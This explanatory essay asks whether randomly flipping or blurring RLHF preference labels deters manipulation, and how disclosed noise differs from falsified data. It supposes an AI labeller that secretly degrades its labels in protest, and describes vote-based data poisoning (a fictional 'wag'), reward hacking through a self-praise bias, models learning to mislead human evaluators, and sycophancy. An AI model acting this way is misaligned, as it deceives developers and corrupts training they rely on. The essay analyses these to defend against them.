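# Adding Noise to Human Feedback: Whether It Prevents Reward Manipulation, and How It Differs from Falsified Data

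## How does human feedback become a reward, and where can it be manipulated?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgements of what the models write. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down a rule for one. Someone can submit judgements designed to make the model behave in a particular way, and the model itself can learn to give responses that earn approval without deserving it. One proposed defence is to add noise before training by reversing some judgements at random, blurring the scores or discarding a share of the data, so that no single judgement has a dependable effect. Whether this could work depends on what happens to a judgement after a person gives it.

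### From a comparison to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model to get high scores from the second model.

The preferences usually come from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares the textbook's title, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking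 a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The resulting preference label contains only the prompt, the two responses and which one the rater preferred, not the rater's reasons.

A reward model turns many such labels into scores. It is typically a pretrained language model whose final output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. To train it they need an assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

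$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring $y$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, averaged over the dataset. If 73 raters in 100 prefer one response, the fitted gap is about 1.

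So the reward model infers how much better a response is from how often raters agree that it is better. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged.

### From a score to a policy

The model in training is the policy. For each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers do not push it toward high scores without limit, because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. (The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short.) The best policy under this compromise has an exact form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

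$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained policy is the base policy with each response reweighted by exp(β × reward). β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the further training moves the policy toward high scores. Liu and colleagues put a weight τ on the penalty instead, which equals 1/β. Many papers call that weight β, so their large β means weak optimisation.

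Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses to a prompt flatter the user, and these all score exactly 1 higher than the rest. The reweighting multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^\beta$. The flattering share rises from 10% to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 2, and 86% at β = 4. A modest, constant error in the score can therefore make most of the policy's responses flattering when β is large. A response that the base policy never produces still has zero probability after reweighting, whatever its score.

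Real scores vary within each group of responses, so the outcome depends on how strongly one optimises. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that display it have a higher mean score than those that don't. Under strong optimisation, the upper tail of the scores determines the outcome, and a few responses with extreme scores can reverse the effect. These results describe an ideal formula, which training algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate when they run close to convergence on a flexible enough model.

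Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, they draw N responses from the base policy, score them, and return the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this, too, is a reweighting. If no two responses tie, each response's probability is multiplied by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher. With N = 4, the highest-scoring response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that best-of-N wins comparisons against the base policy almost as often as any policy at the same KL distance from it could.

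Rescaling the scores affects the two methods differently, which matters for noise. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so halving every score doesn't change its choices. In the exponential formula, halving every score has the same effect as halving β.

### Three kinds of manipulation

A rater or user can submit false feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker wants the model to treat a fictional animal, the wag, as real. He asks the model to choose at random between a sentence saying that wags exist and one saying that they don't, and he upvotes the first whenever it comes up. He asks for a random choice because a vote changes the model most when it could easily have given either answer. After training on a few hundred such votes mixed in with ordinary feedback,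 the model makes false claims about wags in contexts quite unlike the attack.

Raters who have no wish to sabotage training may still misreport their preferences to get a final policy that suits them. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that under one existing training method, a single such rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that no rater, himself included, cares about.

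The policy can also exploit errors in a fixed reward, even when nobody falsifies the feedback. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such an error in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A language model scored responses against a written rubric, and they added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response praised itself. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. Without the bonus, its score on HealthBench, a test of health advice, rose from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus, it fell to 36.1, even though its training reward kept rising.

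Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias is a systematic error that depends on a property of the response, so a policy can learn to produce that property. Such a bias can arise without anyone planting it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies the bias toward long responses as the one policies exploit most often, and attributes it to raters who mistake length for thoroughness. The reward model learns this preference from the ratings, and the policy then pads its responses.

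Lastly, the policy can influence the people who judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and gave hired evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by cherry-picking or inventing evidence. On programming tasks, the evaluators' false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

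Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, how a human rates it, and how the learned reward scores it. If a policy raises only the learned score, a person who reads the output can still reject it. In their experiment the human rating rose too, so that check failed. The experiment does not perfectly separate exploiting the learned reward from misleading people, because the reward was fixed during training and the evaluators came in afterwards. Misleading evaluators affects later rewards when developers train the next model on their approvals. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tied the reward directly to the listener's response. They rewarded a model for how far it shifted the belief of a listener, which was another model rather than a person, and the number of fabricated claims per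 conversation rose more than fourfold.

A model can also raise its reward by flattering the people who rate it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, whose training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the shift to a combination of changes and says that the votes, which can favour agreeable answers, likely amplified it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in production, reports a more ordinary way that votes can lead to the same result. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes cluster. It is less clear how strongly people reward agreement in general. *From Preference Data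 to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) finds a weak tilt toward agreeable answers in three preference datasets, between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points.

The users who voted for the flattering GPT-4o presumably liked it, so their labels were accurate, whereas the wag attacker's votes misrepresented what he believed. The self-praising model required no new votes.

### Where feedback can be degraded

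A developer who wants to degrade feedback can do it to the labels or to the scores. The most direct way is to flip each preference label with a fixed probability *f*, by a procedure that ignores what the responses say (which is also what separates added noise from a falsified label). If a share *p* of raters prefers a response, the share in the flipped data is

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

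Flipping therefore shrinks the average signal toward an even split. With *f* = 0.2, a 73% majority becomes 64%, so the favourite still leads, but by a smaller margin. At *f* = 0.5, no signal is left.

Below that point, a developer who knows *f* can undo the shrinkage on average. Here, that means dividing the surplus over 50% by 0.6, which also increases the sampling error by a factor of 1/0.6. Privacy researchers do this routinely. They call the flipping randomised response and set *f* to $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, as *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) explains. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more flips; for example, ε = 1 gives *f* = 0.27. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) both fit rewards to flipped labels with a loss function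 that corrects for the flips.

Adding random numbers to the scores has a different effect from flipping labels. If the numbers average zero and the developer draws a fresh one each time, each response's average score stays the same. The training objective is also an average, so the ideal policy doesn't change, though training needs more samples to find it. Best-of-N is more sensitive to the noise because it picks a winner using one noisy score per response. The effect also depends on when the developer adds the noise. If they add it to a rater's scores for two responses and then record only which response scored higher, the noise will often reverse close comparisons, and the preference rates will move toward 50%, as they do when labels are flipped.

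Discarding a random share of the labels also preserves the average signal, because reward-model training averages over labels and a random subset has the same expected average as the full set. The sampling error grows, doubling if the developer keeps a quarter of the data, but new labels can replace the discarded ones. On average, random discarding doesn't change the proportion of dishonest labels.

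Coarsening a rating scale permanently discards information without adding randomness. Some raters report how much better one response is than another, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these grades as levels of a continuous reward gap, separated by thresholds. Reducing the grades to a win or loss removes every threshold except the one at zero, so the label still shows which response was preferred but not how strongly, and no later correction can restore the strength from that label alone. The grades did contain real information about strength, since reward models trained on them in the paper predicted the strength of new preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can recover some of this information indirectly from how often raters agree, but only with enough labels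 and only to the extent that its formula describes how people choose.

Coarsening can also distort the average. If marks out of ten are reduced to "good" for 6 and above and "bad" for the rest, a 6 counts the same as a 9, while a 5 and a 6 end up as far apart as a 1 and a 10.

All of these operations treat the wag attacker's vote the same as an honest one. Weakening all votes might still hinder him if his plan depends on a few votes having a large effect. The self-praising policy relied on a bonus that was always available, rather than on individual votes, and the GPT-4o users would have passed any test of honesty. Even if noise does stop someone from lying to the reward model, it is unclear why it would also stop a policy from exploiting the reward or producing answers that charm the people who give feedback.

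## How does added noise differ from falsified labels?

Suppose a rater prefers response A, but the dataset records a preference for B. Someone may have flipped the label at random or reversed it on purpose to help B, and the record would look the same either way. Telling noise from falsification requires knowing how that person chose which labels to change and what they told the data's users.

A record can be wrong without anyone lying. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, trace randomised response to surveys on sensitive subjects such as income, where people tended to give evasive answers. The method flips some answers at random, so any single answer may be false, but the interviewer knows this and how often it happens.

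### Statistical criteria

The main statistical criterion is whether the errors depend on what is being judged. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, study verifiers, which are programs or models that mark another model's answers right or wrong. They count a verifier's errors as random noise if the chance of an error is the same for all answers that deserve the same mark, whatever the question. They call errors systematic if that chance varies with the question or answer, as when a verifier passes any answer that contains a certain keyword.

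A preference label is true if it matches the rater's actual judgment, even a bad one, just as a mark is true if it is the one deserved. A vote for a flattering answer is therefore a true label if the rater liked the flattery. Label flips count as noise only if true labels of the same kind are reversed with the same probability, regardless of what the responses contain. That probability can differ between the two possible labels. For instance, Egashira and colleagues flipped only the passes in some runs and only the fails in others.

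A developer can partly check whether label errors are independent of the policy's behavior. Random noise has the same error rate throughout training, while the rate of a systematic error can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it. If repeated audits against trusted labels show the error rate drifting as the policy changes, at least some of the errors are not random noise.

The developer must also know the flip rate to undo independent flips on average. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, call the noise in randomised response "controllable" because whoever adds it chooses both the method and the level.

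Analysts can also undo some changes that are not noise. For example, a developer could flip 30% of the labels on medical prompts and 10% of the rest, and publish both rates. The flips would depend on content, but an analyst could still correct each group separately.

A published procedure can still add systematic error rather than noise, as a method in Ghazi and colleagues' paper shows. They wanted randomised labels that are right more often for the same privacy, so they use a prior, which is an advance estimate of how likely each label is. For a choice between two responses at *f* = 0.2, their rule outputs the response that the prior gives more than an 80% chance of winning, whatever the rater chose. If neither response passes 80%, the rule flips the rater's choice at the usual rate. The rule protects privacy, and if the prior is accurate, no procedure with the same privacy guarantee outputs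 the true label more often. But whenever the prior for a response is above 80%, the rule discards the rater's vote, and no formula can recover it. The prior can come from a model trained on an earlier batch of labels. If that model overrates long responses, its bias enters the new labels as a systematic error, even though everyone followed the published rule.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare responses A and B 1,000 times and prefer A in 600 cases. The developer flips each label with probability *f* = 0.2. On average, 120 of A's labels move to B and 80 of B's labels move to A, so A keeps about 560. If *p* is A's true share and *p′* its share after flipping, rearranging the earlier formula for flipped labels gives the correction:

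$$p = \frac{p' - f}{1 - 2f}$$

Here that is (0.56 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.60, the share A started with.

The correction is right on average, and it is usually closer with more data. With 1,000 labels, the number of labels for A after flipping has a standard deviation of about 13, so the corrected share usually falls within about 0.02 of 0.60. With only ten comparisons split 6 to 4, the same flipping would put B ahead about 18% of the time. The correction recovers only the share and can't identify which labels were flipped. Of the 560 labels for A, about 480 are genuine and 80 are flips.

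If nobody adds noise but someone who wants B to win changes 200 of A's labels to B, A keeps 400 and B leads. An analyst who mistakes this for random flipping and applies the correction gets (0.40 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.33, which is further from 0.60 than the uncorrected 0.40. Both procedures changed about 200 labels, but the random changes partly cancelled out, while the deliberate ones all favored B. Random flipping at any rate below one half shrinks A's lead without reversing it on average, and the developer would have to flip every label to lower A's expected count from 600 to 400.

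The count of 400 could come from 400 honest votes for A, from 600 honest votes for A of which 200 were then falsified, or from about 333 honest votes for A and random flipping at *f* = 0.2. The correction works only for someone who knows from outside the data which of these happened.

Reward-model training needs a different form of the correction, because most prompts have too few comparisons to estimate a share. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* builds it into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Let ℓ(*y*) be the ordinary loss for label *y*. The corrected loss for an observed label ỹ is

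$$(1-f)\,\ell(\tilde y) - f\,\ell(\text{opposite of } \tilde y)$$

Averaged over the random flips, this loss equals (1 − 2*f*) times the loss on the true label, so the best-fitting scores are the same, on average, as they would be without noise. A more obvious method keeps the ordinary loss and has the model predict the label after random flipping, by replacing each predicted probability *P* with (1 − 2*f*)*P* + *f*. The paper introduced the new loss because its error guarantee for the more obvious method held only when the noise was light. Weng, He and Zhou (2026) later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the more obvious method also achieves a near-optimal error rate. Both methods require the developer to know *f*.

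### Formal models of corruption

Weng and colleagues model bad data of unknown origin with Huber corruption, a statistical model from 1964. Each label comes from the honest distribution with probability 1 − α, and from another distribution that the analyst doesn't know with probability α. The corrupted labels are therefore a random subset of the data.

Zhou and colleagues assume a stronger adversary, who inspects the dataset first and can then change up to a share α of the labels to any value. He can therefore choose the changes that do the most damage.

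With α = 0.2 and an opponent who wants B to win, the same 1,000 comparisons come out as follows.

| Procedure | Labels actually changed | Labels left for A | Share for A after the correction for *f* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flipping, *f* = 0.2 | about 200 | about 560 | 0.60 |
| Huber corruption, α = 0.2, replacements all favour B | about 120 | about 480 | 0.47 |
| Adversary who inspects the labels, α = 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 0.33 |

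Huber corruption does less damage than the inspecting adversary because it replaces about 80 labels that already favoured B.

Randomised response is a special case of Huber corruption. Replacing 40% of the labels with fair coin tosses reverses 20% of them, which is flipping at *f* = 0.2. Mathematically, the difference between noise and corruption is what the analyst knows about how the labels were changed. An analyst who knows that the replacements came from a fair coin can correct for them, but the same labels can be corrupt for an analyst who wasn't told about the coin.

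Real attackers may not fit either model, because both let the adversary change only labels. The attacker who promoted the fictional wag also wrote the prompts, and so created the comparisons he voted on.

The effect of falsification also depends on whether it comes before or after the noise. If dishonest raters turn 200 of A's votes into votes for B and the developer then flips labels at *f* = 0.2, the expected count for A is 440. The correction converts this to a share of 0.40, so the noise neither reduces nor increases the effect of the falsification. If the developer flips first, leaving 560, and an intruder then changes 200 of the stored labels, A has 360 and the corrected share is 0.27. Here the correction multiplies the intruder's effect by 1/(1 − 2*f*), or 1.67. The same factor appears in Weng and colleagues' error bounds for noise combined with corruption. A developer who flips labels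 therefore has more reason to guard the stored file than one who keeps them raw.

### Disclosure and intent

Unlike these criteria, US rules on research misconduct concern honesty. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), falsification includes altering or leaving out data so that the record no longer accurately represents the research. The current section, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Falsification* (2024), has the same wording.

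Under the current rules in *Title 42* of the eCFR, the government's regularly updated but unofficial online Code of Federal Regulations, a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the research community's accepted practices. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the research institution or the US Department of Health and Human Services must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence. Whoever decides the case must also consider credible evidence of honest error or a difference of opinion. The rules cover research that the US Public Health Service funds, so they wouldn't apply to most companies' feedback data, but they treat accepted practice, intent and proof as separate questions, which are easy to confuse.

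The federal definition of falsification depends on whether the record accurately represents the research. Random changes are not exempt, and a change isn't falsification merely because someone chose it for its content. A dataset of flipped labels is accurate if its documentation gives the procedure and rate used to flip them, but inaccurate if it is presented as raw votes. The definition also covers omission, so a developer can falsify a dataset by quietly dropping inconvenient votes, even without editing any labels.

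Adding noise and falsifying labels are both deliberate, so the relevant difference in intent is whether someone means to mislead. A developer who uses randomised response intends to make some records wrong, but doesn't intend anyone to believe that all of them are right.

Honest documentation would normally include the original labels, but this can conflict with protecting raters' privacy. In the strictest arrangement that *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* considers, a randomiser on the rater's side randomly flips some labels before the developer sees them. The developer never has the originals, so the only accurate record they can keep is a description of the procedure and the rate at which it flips labels.

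### Cases where the criteria disagree

Suppose a data team flips 20% of the labels at random and hands over the file as raw votes. The data team could correct for this noise, but the training team can't because they don't know about it. They read A's 56% as the true share and fit a reward gap of 0.24 instead of 0.41, though they still rank A first. If they check the labels on comparisons with undisputed answers, they will find many errors and may well blame the raters. The individual labels aren't falsified the way an attacker's are, because no one chose them for their content. But the description of the dataset is false, and that could be enough to count as falsification under the federal wording.

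Secretly changing labels for a good cause is harder to judge, but it is still falsification. Suppose A is the longer response in every comparison, and an earlier test showed that it won 200 of its 600 votes only because of its length. An engineer changes 200 labels from A to B and tells nobody. She wants to remove a bias, and the resulting reward model may be better than one trained on the raw votes. But the changed labels now record raters as preferring B when they preferred A.

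A second engineer makes the same changes but keeps the original labels, publishes the rule she used, and gives her evidence about length. Her training labels are identical to the first engineer's, so the reward model is too, apart from chance variation in training. Her labels could also be identical to a saboteur's, since all three leave A with 400. But she hasn't falsified anything, because her record describes the labels as adjusted, and she hasn't added noise, because she picked the labels for their content. Her correction may still be wrong, since perhaps the longer responses really were more thorough and the earlier test was wrong about the raters' reasons. A colleague who thinks so can examine her evidence and restore the original votes, but the first engineer's colleagues can't.

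Careless raters fit neither definition. If someone clicks at random on 40% of comparisons, they reverse about 20% of the labels, just as a developer would at *f* = 0.2. But nobody set this rate, and it probably depends on the responses, because people are more likely to skim long or difficult ones. A developer can estimate the rate by mixing in comparisons with undisputed answers, but the estimate applies to the other comparisons only if raters are equally careless on them. Weng and colleagues also mention raters who disguise their preferences because they worry about privacy. If each rater does this privately and in their own way, the labels look random, but the developer doesn't know the error rate needed to correct them.

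Most carelessness is honest error, but the federal standard also includes recklessness. A rater who certifies that she read every response, but clicked through without reading any, has misrepresented her work even if she did not want to favour A or B.

Label smoothing at 80/20 leaves the recorded labels unchanged but trains the model as if each recorded winner had won 80% of the time. Across the 1,000 comparisons, the average target for A is exactly 0.56, which matches the expected share after random flipping at *f* = 0.2. The average loss also matches its expected value under flipping. But smoothing involves no randomness and gives raters no privacy, because the file still contains their real votes. Smoothing adds a fraction of the loss for the opposite label, whereas the corrected loss above subtracts one.

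### Alabama's case against noise in the census

Some people object to added noise even when it is disclosed. In March 2021, Alabama, one of its congressmen and two voters sued the US Department of Commerce and its Census Bureau over the Bureau's plan to use differential privacy in the 2020 census. The Bureau had announced the noise before it released the data, but the State of Alabama's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) accused it of deciding to produce "manipulated redistricting data".

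The State of Alabama argued that the law required the Census Bureau both to protect respondents' privacy and to give the states true, usable population counts. It accepted that the Bureau could improve its privacy methods, but not by supplying false counts. It added that the 2010 safeguards seemed to have worked, since nobody had reported an outsider accessing an identified person's responses.

In a procedural filing, *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Request for the Appointment of a Three-Judge Court* (2021), the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that the Census Bureau was using differential privacy, which adds the noise, to protect respondents' confidential data. Ballot Access News explained that with enough published totals in different formats, someone can reconstruct individual records and then use commercial databases to attach names to them. On this view, the 2010 record is only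 limited reassurance, because an outsider could reconstruct responses from published tables without breaking into anything.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) called differential privacy "a method of disclosure avoidance". A Daily Journal news report described it as adding "intentional errors" to the data. Both descriptions are accurate, so knowing that errors are intentional isn't enough to tell whether the data was falsified.

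The court didn't settle the question either. According to the American Redistricting Project, in June 2021 the judges refused to block the Bureau's plan and dismissed several claims for lack of standing or ripeness, meaning that the plaintiffs weren't entitled to bring them or had brought them too early. TribLive reported that the claim about inaccurate data was among those dismissed, while claims about how the Bureau had made its decision could go ahead. Loyola Law School's *Alabama v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce II (Raimondo)* (2021) records that the plaintiffs then asked to drop the case and that it ended that September without prejudice, so they could sue again.

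Alabama's objection has some force when people use individual figures. Errors that average out across the country can still matter to a mapmaker who needs the population of one small area. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because a reward model learns from thousands of them together. But the objection applies when someone uses labels one at a time, for example to decide whether a particular rater is competent. With flipping at *f* = 0.2, even a perfect rater would appear to get one in five of the undisputed comparisons wrong. Anyone who receives such a file needs to know how the developer produced it and what it can't be used for.

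### When the labeller is an AI model

Developers also use AI models as labellers. Anthropic has its model Claude create many kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. A model that objects to a project could degrade its labels in protest.

If the model reverses only the labels that would advance the project's aims, it is falsifying them, and the inspecting adversary is the right formal model. It may be better placed than an outside attacker, because it reads every comparison as part of its job. If it flips labels at random, it does much less damage, and the ranking is preserved on average. But this noise is hidden from the developer, who believes the labels are the model's real judgements and doesn't know the flip rate needed to correct them. Random flipping therefore deceives the developer just as selective flipping does.

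Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, says that Claude may challenge an instruction it considers wrong and may refuse to help as a conscientious objector, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic. Claude should express disagreement through channels that its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users) would endorse, rather than by acting on its own, and it should not try to deceive or manipulate them. Under these rules Claude could decline to label the comparisons or explain its objection, but it could not accept the job and secretly spoil the data, whether by flipping labels at random or by making targeted changes.

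Anthropic's reasons for this caution apply well to labelling. Claude often sees only part of a situation, and can't always verify what it has been told or consult anyone before acting. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Its mistakes can also repeat across many conversations. A human labeller who misjudges a project spoils only their own share of the data, but a model that labels the whole dataset could repeat the misjudgement throughout, and those errors would not cancel out.

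Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task where possible, just as a surgeon should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway. Refusing a labelling job at the start leaves the developer with no labels and a clear reason, whereas stopping midway leaves a partial dataset. That dataset could be unbalanced if the model labelled the comparisons it found acceptable and skipped the rest.

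The constitution describes what Anthropic is aiming for but can't guarantee how a model behaves, so a developer still has to check the labels. Comparing them with undisputed answers would expose a model that flips labels at random, because its errors would appear at roughly the same rate on every subject. The same check would expose selective falsification only if it included answers on the subject the model objects to. Otherwise the model could score perfectly and still have reversed every label on that subject.

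## What does random label flipping do to training, and what does it cost?

If raters prefer response A to response B with probability *p* and a developer flips each label with probability *f*, A wins when a vote for A survives or a vote for B flips. The earlier formula for flipped labels can therefore also be written as

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-2f)\,p$$

Random flipping at any rate *f* below one half leaves the majority preference unchanged, so a reward model with enough data will still put the two responses in the right order. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly from preference labels without a separate reward model.

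Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove that if a reward ranks every pair of responses correctly, the policy trained on it does better on the true reward than the base policy did. Their theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the improvement, though, and flipping labels can make it smaller.

### The reward gap shrinks and hits a ceiling

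The reward model infers a reward gap from how often A wins, so flipping changes the gap it learns to

$$g' = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Even if every rater prefers A, randomly flipping a share *f* of the labels means A wins only 1 − *f* of the comparisons. The learned reward gap therefore cannot exceed log((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 2.2 at *f* = 0.1.

| True reward gap | Gap learned at *f* = 0.1 | Gap learned at *f* = 0.25 |
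|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Small gaps shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2*f*. Large gaps shrink much more, because they run into the ceiling.

The ceiling comes from how the loss weights mistakes. In Bradley–Terry training, each label pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model currently gives the opposite outcome. At a gap of 2.2, the model gives A a 90% chance of winning, so a label for A pushes the gap up with strength 0.1 and a label for B pushes it down with strength 0.9. If raters unanimously prefer A and *f* = 0.1, there are nine labels for A for every one for B, so the pushes cancel and the gap stops growing.

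The ceiling applies only to responses that raters compare directly. If A beats B by a true gap of 2 and B beats C by another 2, a model trained on only those two comparisons at *f* = 0.1 will learn a gap of 1.42 for each and put A 2.83 above C, which exceeds the ceiling. The developer can also remove the ceiling, on average, by applying the previous section's correction for a known flip rate.

### Noise as weaker optimisation

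Suppose the base policy produces two responses equally often, their true reward gap is 1, and the optimisation strength is β = 2. Training on clean labels raises the probability of the favoured response from 50% to 88%. With uncorrected flips, it rises to only 82.5% at *f* = 0.1 and 72% at *f* = 0.25.

A developer could have reached 72% by training on the clean labels with β of about 0.94. For this pair, flipping a quarter of the labels has the same effect as cutting the optimisation strength by slightly more than half. Best-of-N selection wouldn't change, as long as the reward model had enough data to rank the responses correctly.

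The noise shrinks large gaps more than small ones, so no single smaller β reproduces its effect for every pair. It most weakens the preferences raters feel most sure about. Suppose one of two responses reveals somebody's home address, the true gap against it is 5, and the base policy again produces both equally often. At β = 2 with clean labels, the policy gives the harmful response about once in 22,000 attempts. At *f* = 0.1, it does so about once in 73. Keeping the labels clean and lowering β to 1.55, which has the same effect as this noise on a gap of 1, would raise the rate only to about one in 2,300.

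Training harder does not always cancel the effect of flipped labels, as it would if noise only weakened optimisation. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested this with DPO on GPT-2-large, a small older model that they trained to write positive film reviews. When they swapped the winner and loser in 10% or 30% of pairs, the policy moved away from its base more slowly over one pass through the data, as it would under weaker optimisation. But with 40% of pairs swapped, stronger optimisation did not bring the policy back to the level it reached on clean data. Raising β magnifies whatever the model has learned, including its sampling errors, and flipping makes those errors larger relative to the signal.

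### The same effect without the randomness

Label smoothing produces the same shrinkage without the extra sampling error. In terms of the ordinary loss ℓ, a target of 1 − *f* for the recorded winner means training on

$$(1-f)\,\ell(y) + f\,\ell(\text{opposite of } y)$$

This is also the expected loss after flipping, so with unlimited data the two procedures lead to the same scores. With limited data they differ, because smoothing applies the average of the two terms to every label, while flipping applies one of them at random.

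A label for A and a label for B pull on the gap in opposite directions, and their pulls always differ by 1, so random flipping adds *f*(1 − *f*) to the variance of each label's pull. For a comparison that raters split 73 to 27, the total variance is 1.7 times what smoothing would give at *f* = 0.1, and 4.8 times at *f* = 0.25. A developer who flips labels would need proportionally more of them to match the precision of smoothing.

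Anyone who has the true labels and wants only the shrinkage should therefore use label smoothing. Labels need to be flipped only when the stored data must not reveal how someone voted. Randomised response flips labels at the rate *f* = $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, so the ceiling on the learned reward gap, log((1 − *f*)/*f*), equals ε. At ε = 1, a reward model trained without a correction cannot learn a gap above 1 for any pair.

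### Can noise prevent overconfidence?

Shrinking reward gaps on purpose can be reasonable. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, and the ordinary loss on that label keeps falling as the gap grows. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore increase the gap without limit, even on a pair where a hundred raters would have split 60 to 40. The policy then trains on reward differences that raters' preferences don't support. With smoothing, the loss on that single label is lowest at a gap of log((1 − *f*)/*f*) and rises beyond it.

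In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders. They measured the strength of each preference by the average gap between the models' scores for the preferred and rejected responses. They smoothed labels only where this average was near zero, to stop the reward model from overfitting, and reversed labels that looked wrong. Together with a margin in the loss that varied with preference strength, these changes made the later reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final policy.

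Flipping labels regularises less well than smoothing them. A flexible model can memorise a flipped label and learn a large gap in the wrong direction, which makes it overconfident about an error. If the developer draws fresh flips on every pass over the data, the average effect on each pair approaches that of smoothing. A privacy scheme usually can't do this, because it flips each label once and stores the result. The need for regularisation is therefore mostly a reason to use smoothing, ideally on the pairs where it is warranted.

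### The price in labels

Flipping each label with probability *f* multiplies a majority's lead by 1 − 2*f* but leaves the sampling error about the same size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so restoring the original precision takes 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many labels. This holds whether or not the developer corrects for the flips, because the correction increases the lead and the error by the same factor.

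| Flip rate | Highest gap the model can learn (equal to ε) | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 1,563 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2,778 |
| 0.27 | 1.0 | 4,700 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 6,250 |
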